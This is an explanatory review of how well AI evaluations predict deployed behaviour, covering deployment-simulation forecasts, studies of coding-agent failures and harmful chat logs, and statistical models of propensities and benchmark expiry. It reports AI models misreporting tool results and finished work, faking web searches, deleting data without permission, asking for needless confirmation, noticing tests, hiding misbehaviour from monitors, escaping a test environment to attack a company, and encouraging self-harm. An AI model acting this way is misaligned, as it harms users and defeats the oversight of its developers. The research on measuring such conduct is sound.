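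A tester could run such an experiment on the model that preferred a guaranteed $400. The tester would find a direction that separates the model's cautious betting choices from its bold ones, then remove that direction while the model gives medical advice or decides whether to delete files. If the model became less cautious there too, and removing random directions of the same size had no such effect, the same tendency would probably cause all three kinds of caution. If only its betting changed, its caution in the other two situations would probably have a different cause, even if it had scored 90% on all three tests.

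## Comparing test results with behaviour in real use

The most direct way to check whether test results carry over to real use is to predict how often a behaviour will occur after a model's release, then count how often it does. This works even if nobody knows what causes the behaviour inside the model, and it covers the whole service people use, including its standing instructions and tools. Few outsiders can see enough real conversations to do this, so the most detailed attempt comes from a developer, OpenAI.

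### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take recent conversations between users and the model already in service, after software has removed identifying details. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply.

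An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then freeze the graders, which are language models instructed to decide whether a reply shows a particular misbehaviour. The share of replies a grader flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the flagged rate with the forecast.

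Real conversations contain ordinary requests in roughly the proportions that users send them, whereas the misconduct rate in a staged scenario depends on how researchers wrote it. Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of items from standard tests.

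The researchers applied the method to three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The researchers made the forecasts for the first two releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards and registered new forecasts one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set of forecasts.

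### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler predictions. One was based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The difficult prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, which makes 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, deployment simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Deployment simulation therefore did better partly because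 a large sample of real traffic can show changes in rare behaviour that a small set of prompts misses.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and real rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The two correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, forecasts and outcomes correlate at about 0.88, but simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

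The assumption of no change was in fact hard to beat. The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as support). The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Some of the best and worst were:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
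|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and showed the behaviour nearly disappearing, but it tripled. On the registered measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to common behaviours, the success with tool results and the failure with untrue facts almost exactly offset each other. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

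Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. But they could identify these 11 only after the release, and assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often predicted changes occur. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and the rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them.

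A developer can do better by replaying the same conversations with both models and comparing the two simulated rates, as the researchers did for the 92% figure. If the simulation halves the apparent rate of a behaviour in both models, the comparison still shows which model does it more. The method is therefore more reliable for determining which of two models misbehaves more often than for estimating exact rates.

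### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, for example in how its tools respond. It can also be wrong because conversations change after the release, when users bring new requests and the earlier replies in each conversation come from the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. This gives a third rate, which lies between the forecast and the real one in the following sense:

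real rate / forecast = (rate on new conversations / forecast) × (real rate / rate on new conversations)

A forecast's error can be split into two factors. The first compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares a simulation with real use for the same model and the same kind of conversation, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. As an invented example, suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay of new conversations gives 12 and the real rate is 36. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3.6, which is 1.2 from the change in conversations multiplied by 3 from the simulation. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

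Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the change in conversations contributed at most that much to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and they have since changed it. That is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask. But they identified the problem after seeing the outcomes, and only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

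Rates in real use also change over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so some of this variation may come from the service and some from its users. Whatever the cause, a forecast needs to state the period it covers. The researchers counted GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release, and a forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong a month later.

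### Behaviour that replayed conversations miss

The clearest limit of testing on sampled conversations is that it can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would happen about ten times in every 100 million real conversations. OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments can practically measure at about one in 200,000 messages. Developers still need staged scenarios and deliberate attacks to look for severe failures this rare.

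The sample also leaves out many kinds of use. The ChatGPT study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, programming agents, API requests and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Some serious incidents happen before a model has any users. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Old conversations also can't contain requests that people will think of only once a more capable model or a new tool is available.

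There is little evidence of how well the audit detects new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught it before that release. This was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the whole period, and it was fairly common.

Outside researchers also lack access to the conversations, which are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error in the main study was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data, surprisingly close given WildChat's age. But errors for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as for the others. An outsider could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot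 produces hateful content, but it would be a poor guide to how often an agent lies about its work.

### Coding agents and what the graders can see

Agents' past tasks are hard to replay because the agents' actions depend on files, websites and other services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real files and services could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

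OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued every task from the same point. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Because the tasks were identical, a difference this large must come mostly from the models or their system prompts, which also differed.

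It is less certain that Astra will misbehave half as often in real work. The judge mistook the simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, so they were still somewhat recognisable. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The result was almost the same without the tasks where either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. The difference between the models is therefore unlikely to come from stated suspicion, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

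The monitor also relied partly on the models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This matters most for subtle deception, because actions such as deleting a database are visible whatever the reasoning contains.

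Counting again after release would not expose a fault in the grader. Suppose the same grader does both counts and misses half of all false claims about finished work. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000 both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast and the later count will both be 10 per 100,000, half the true rate. Their agreement shows only that the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, so researchers need a separate check of the grader's accuracy, such as having people label a sample of replies.

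### Studies of models already in use

Researchers outside OpenAI have studied real conversations without forecasting behaviour. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents and made the logs public. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, counting only those where the developer objected or corrected the agent. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates for lack of evidence. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

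The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of episodes. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, but 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. These results come from long, messy work that can't be reproduced by replaying one reply. Most of the researchers work at universities, but one is at Google, which makes one of the agents in the study.

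However, the definition limits what the counts mean, because a developer who quietly fixes a bug or never notices a false report leaves no trace in the log. Tang and colleagues also found that in 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself only after the developer objected. This figure is high partly because a mistake that an agent fixes before anyone objects usually doesn't count as an episode.

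Causes are harder still to establish. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. The share of broken instructions can grow even when agents break instructions less often. If episodes per 1,000 messages fell from 30 to 16 and broken instructions from 10 to 8 (invented figures), their share would rise from a third to a half. The decline in episodes could come from better models, changes in the work people delegate or developers checking less carefully. One of the two sets of logs doesn't record which model was in use, and nearly all the replies in the other came from Claude models, so the study can't compare models. Tang and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusions from the trends, or from the differences between agents in code editors and on the command line.

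*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported that using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. The logs show that such failures happen in real use, but they can't be used to estimate how often they happen among ordinary users, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion.

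Conversations like these are also hard to test with deployment simulation. Replaying message 500 shows how a new model would answer a user whom the old model has already praised as a genius hundreds of times, but not whether the conversation would have reached that point with the new model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were looking at average rates across all traffic, which a few extreme conversations would barely affect.

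Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. The researchers leave open whether the romantic messages kept people talking, or whether people who were already deeply attached both wrote more and drew such replies from the chatbot. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports a similar correlation in OpenAI's logs, where conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. A worsening mood is therefore a useful sign of where to look for faults, but a distressing subject could both upset the user and make it harder for the model to reply well.

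Replaying a conversation gives better evidence about causes, because the researchers hold the user's words fixed and change the model. It can't measure the effect on the user, who never sees the new reply. For that, researchers need to assign people at random to different versions of a service. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a deployed agent's conversations within a randomised trial, including whether the agent was sycophantic and whether this harmed the results. Randomly giving some people access to an agent can show the agent's overall effect on them. But some users invite more flattery than others, so even within a trial, differences between users could explain worse results among the most flattered. To isolate the effect of flattery, the researchers would have to randomise how much the agent flatters.

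## Predicting unseen tasks and later models

The natural way to check a claimed stable property is to predict a model's behaviour in untested cases and see how often the predictions are right. OpenAI did this for misbehaviour in ChatGPT, and researchers have done the same for new questions, new benchmarks and later models.

### Questions and models on one scale

A score of 70% on a benchmark doesn't tell you how likely a model is to answer a particular new question, which may be much harder than the old ones. Psychologists met this problem in human testing and developed item response theory, which places the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

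P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one point above difficulty, the probability is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. A tester who has estimated θ from one set of questions can predict the result on any other question whose a and b are known.

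Psychologists usually estimate a question's difficulty, b, from the answers of many test-takers, so a new question has no known difficulty until many people have answered it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues avoided this for language models by having a model rate each question against written descriptions of 18 kinds of demand. A tester can then make predictions about a question that no model has answered.

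### Propensities with two limits

More ability never makes a correct answer less likely, but more caution can. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model tends to succeed if its propensity θ lies inside the band:

P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

The first σ is small when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. If r is half the width of the band, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the sides of the curve steeper for narrow bands, and A = 1/σ(a′r)², which makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The probability is about 50% at either limit of the band.

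One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the best choice. Higher values of θ mean more aversion to risk, and the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, this gives r = 2, a′ ≈ 1.65 and A ≈ 1.08. A model at the upper limit has a probability of 1.08 × σ(1.65 × 4) × σ(0), or about 54%. The study also measured where models lie on this scale when they have no system prompt, so the formula gives predictions for them:

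| Risk aversion (θ) | Probability of choosing the $30 gamble |
|---|---|
| −2.79 (Llama 3.2) | 63% |
| −1.34 (GPT-4o) | 99% |
| −1 (middle of the band) | 100% |
| 1.10 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | 49% |
| 3 | 4% |

Llama 3.2 and the DeepSeek model would both fail fairly often, Llama by choosing the $500 too often and DeepSeek by choosing the certain $10 too often. The success rate on this one question can't show which mistake a model tends to make, so a tester needs questions with different bands to locate the model. The earlier choice between $400 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000 has only an upper limit, because the gamble is worth more on average and even the most reckless model would pick it. The first σ then drops out of the formula, which becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve in reverse.

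### How well the ratings predicted new answers

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 250 questions for each of four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red or blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give answers beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy enough that ability would hardly matter. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands by following written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. The researchers then ran 12 models with no system prompt and with system prompts that asked for each level.

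For most models and propensities, the measured level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or more. But a reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B reached only 0.41 on risk aversion, and Llama 3.2 stayed on the prudent side of the ultracrepidarianism scale even when prompted to overreach. The estimate for o1 under the most prudent prompt was −13.68, give or take 393. Its level was probably so far outside the range the questions covered that almost any extreme value would have fitted its answers.

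These results show that the method can detect a propensity induced by a prompt. They describe the weights and the prompt together, and a model that gambles when instructed to may not tend to gamble without the instruction. The levels measured with no system prompt are closer to a property of the model itself, but each comes from a single set of questions, and a single model assigned the bands for those questions.

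The researchers also tested predictions on 360 questions of another kind. Each came with a passage of text, but half of the passages didn't contain the answer. Ten models answered the questions under prompts for low, neutral and high ultracrepidarianism. A statistical program then used ratings of the questions on the 18 kinds of demand to predict which ones each prompted model would get right. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.676 to 0.694 (guessing would score 0.5).

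In another test with 12 models and six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, the program learned from five benchmarks and predicted results on the sixth. Ratings for three propensities raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When the training questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. So the ratings helped more with unfamiliar benchmarks, though not by much.

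The program's inputs describe the questions and do not include the θ measured for each model, so the gain shows only that it helps to know which questions tend to make a model overreach. These tests therefore don't support the conclusion by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks. It remains untested whether a model with a high θ on the first 250 questions overreaches on a new benchmark as often as the curve implies. One could test this by inserting each model's measured θ into the formula, calculating P for every new question and comparing the predictions with the results.

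### Separating ability from size

Other researchers predict scores on whole benchmarks. They start from a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and try to explain it with a few underlying abilities. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares two ways to do this. Social scientists use factor analysis, in which a model's list of scores x is

x = Lf + e

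where f contains the model's hidden abilities, L is how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is error. Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which predict a score from the amount of computation c used in training:

score = σ(β log c + α)

Yangjun Ruan and colleagues replaced log c in this formula with a few ability values, which they extracted from existing scores using principal component analysis. They could then predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks from weaker models' results.

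Model size complicates both approaches, because larger models do better at nearly everything. In a factor analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. In Ruan and colleagues' data on 77 models, the first principal component explained about 80%. Kearns argues that such a factor mostly reflects model size rather than general intelligence. Principal component analysis also has no separate term for error, so if a benchmark contains wrong answer keys, or some models saw its questions in training, it treats the resulting differences as differences in ability.

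Kearns's structured capabilities model combines scaling laws with factor analysis by assuming that an AI model's size helps to determine its abilities, which in turn determine its scores up to some error. In effect, the method looks for groups of benchmarks on which the same models do unusually well for their size. If models that are surprisingly good at one kind of logic puzzle are also surprisingly good at another, that is evidence of an ability that size alone doesn't explain.

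Kearns fitted all three to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models. The structured model fitted the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach. This is stronger evidence for the abilities than a good fit alone, because a method that had fitted only the quirks of particular benchmarks should do worse on new ones. But the left-out tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, the same collection as the others, and predicting one written puzzle from others is much easier than predicting how well an agent will run a customer's account. The method also requires each model's size, which companies often don't disclose for commercial models.

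### Old models in new papers

Published claims are often about "language models" in general, which includes models that don't exist yet. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example "Large language models achieve 68%", which presents one past result as a fact about a changing population. The paper uses the term "claim currency" for how well evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. A ranking of models may be out of date after one release, while a finding about how far students trust chatbots may hold for much longer.

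Many results concern older models by the time they are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared or tested language models. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it excludes publications whose newest model had no identified successor. Gabashvili also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that across 5,343 medical publications, the newest model in each was typically 14.2 months old at publication.

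Slow peer review is only part of the reason. Of the journal articles whose models had been overtaken by a successor by publication, 80.6% were already out of date in this sense when the journal received them. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a typical case, an April 2026 paper that compares doctoral students with "generative AI" and finds that the students do better on some kinds of question. All of the AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so even if the comparison is sound, its result is about GPT-4o rather than generative AI in general.

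A newer model doesn't automatically make an older result wrong, as Gabashvili points out. Someone has to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Fifty findings, repeated on newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-ran the original set-ups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to effect size by release date and compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding "expired" if the trend's value was a fifth of the original effect or less.

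| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, inventing names of software packages, vulnerability to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Model judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

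One of the expired findings comes from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. If the effect is simply that percentage, the finding expires once the trend falls to 11%, a rate that would still be a serious problem for anyone writing a thesis. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other models still did. Because expiry depends on the trend, a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in a few models, so expiry doesn't show whether a particular model is free of the problem.

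Findings that no longer hold lasted about 16 months on average, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after a paper described the behaviour, while the stereotype of Black women as "resilient" persisted for more than three years.

The findings that disappeared were mostly failures at tasks with a correct answer, and those that lasted were mostly preferences. This is possibly because developers can train a model to count the letters in "strawberry" once the mistake becomes famous, but there is no correct answer for how much to praise a poem. The pattern has many exceptions. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception expired, and only three of the ten about models as judges and raters persisted or grew stronger. Developers are also most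 likely to hear about and fix the widely cited findings, so less cited ones may last longer.

Newer models don't always have much better skills than older ones. In Mäntylä's *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), eight new models decided which papers belonged in literature reviews. They scored 0.365 on average, compared with 0.347 for seven older models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores depended more on the review than on the model.

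An effect can also disappear from the original test but persist under other conditions. One of the expired findings is that models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. But Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and all seven models tested gave in more often as conversations grew longer. As in *PropensityBench*, some of that rise may come from having more chances to fail. Even so, someone who repeated only the short test would underestimate how often a persistent user gets a model to agree to something false. "Expired" means only that newer models no longer show the effect under the original conditions. The range of conditions tested matters as much for a claim that a fault has gone as for a claim that it exists.

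### A worked test of caution

Suppose a tester believes a model is unusually cautious and wants to know how far its caution generalises. The numbers in this example are invented.

The tester first limits the claim to one dated snapshot of the model, which excludes the next version, and to English, default settings and no assigned persona. The claim is that the model picks the safer of two reasonable options more often than other models do, both in written answers and when it acts as an agent.

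Next, the tester lists eight types of situation in that range: bets, travel, insurance, investments, chess, medical advice, deleting files, and managing a customer's account with real tools. For each type, the tester collects 200 different situations and randomizes the wording and the order of the options each time. Every model answers each situation once, because varied situations are more useful here than repeated ones.

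The tester holds out three task types, chosen at random, while forming the claim. Here they are medical advice, deleting files and the customer's account. Holding out 200 more bets would be a much weaker test, because new bets resemble old ones and the developer may have trained the model on that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) shows that such training distorts comparisons between models even though, unlike training on the test questions, it isn't cheating. The model is less likely to have the same advantage on whole task types that the tester holds out, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

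On the five remaining types, the model picks the safer option 80% of the time, while ten comparison models average 60%. If caution is one tendency across all the types, the 20-point gap should also appear on the held-out types. Before running the model on those, the tester runs the comparison models on them, adds 20 points to their average for each type and registers the results as predictions. The tester also registers that the predictions will count as successful if their average error is smaller than the baseline's and none is off by more than 10 points.

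The baseline prediction is that this model behaves like the average of the others. The self-prediction experiments showed that this baseline can be hard to beat. Without it, the tester might be impressed by a model that gives cautious medical advice 86% of the time, when any other model would do so 70% of the time.

| Held-out type | Baseline: average of other models | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
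| Medical advice | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| Deleting files | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Customer's account | 50% | 70% | 48% |

The prediction is off by 10 points on average, only slightly less than the baseline, which assumes the model is typical and is off by about 11. The claim also fails the second criterion, because its prediction for the customer's account is off by 22 points. With 200 situations per type, the standard error of each result is at most about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a miss that large.

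The most useful result, which the average error alone would hide, is that the model's extra caution carried over to two new subjects but not to work as an agent. To find out whether the subject or the scaffold is responsible, the tester can present the same account decisions as written questions. If the 20-point gap returns, the scaffold is the more likely cause, perhaps because an agent has to identify the risks itself.

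Three held-out types are too few for much confidence, even if the prediction beats the baseline on all three. If the gap carried no information, and the prediction was as likely to do worse than the baseline as better, it would still beat the baseline on all three types one time in eight. With eight held-out types, it would beat the baseline on all of them one time in 256.

The tester may now want to claim only that the model is unusually cautious in written answers. This claim fits all the results, but the tester chose it after seeing them, so it needs to be tested on new held-out types before anyone relies on it.
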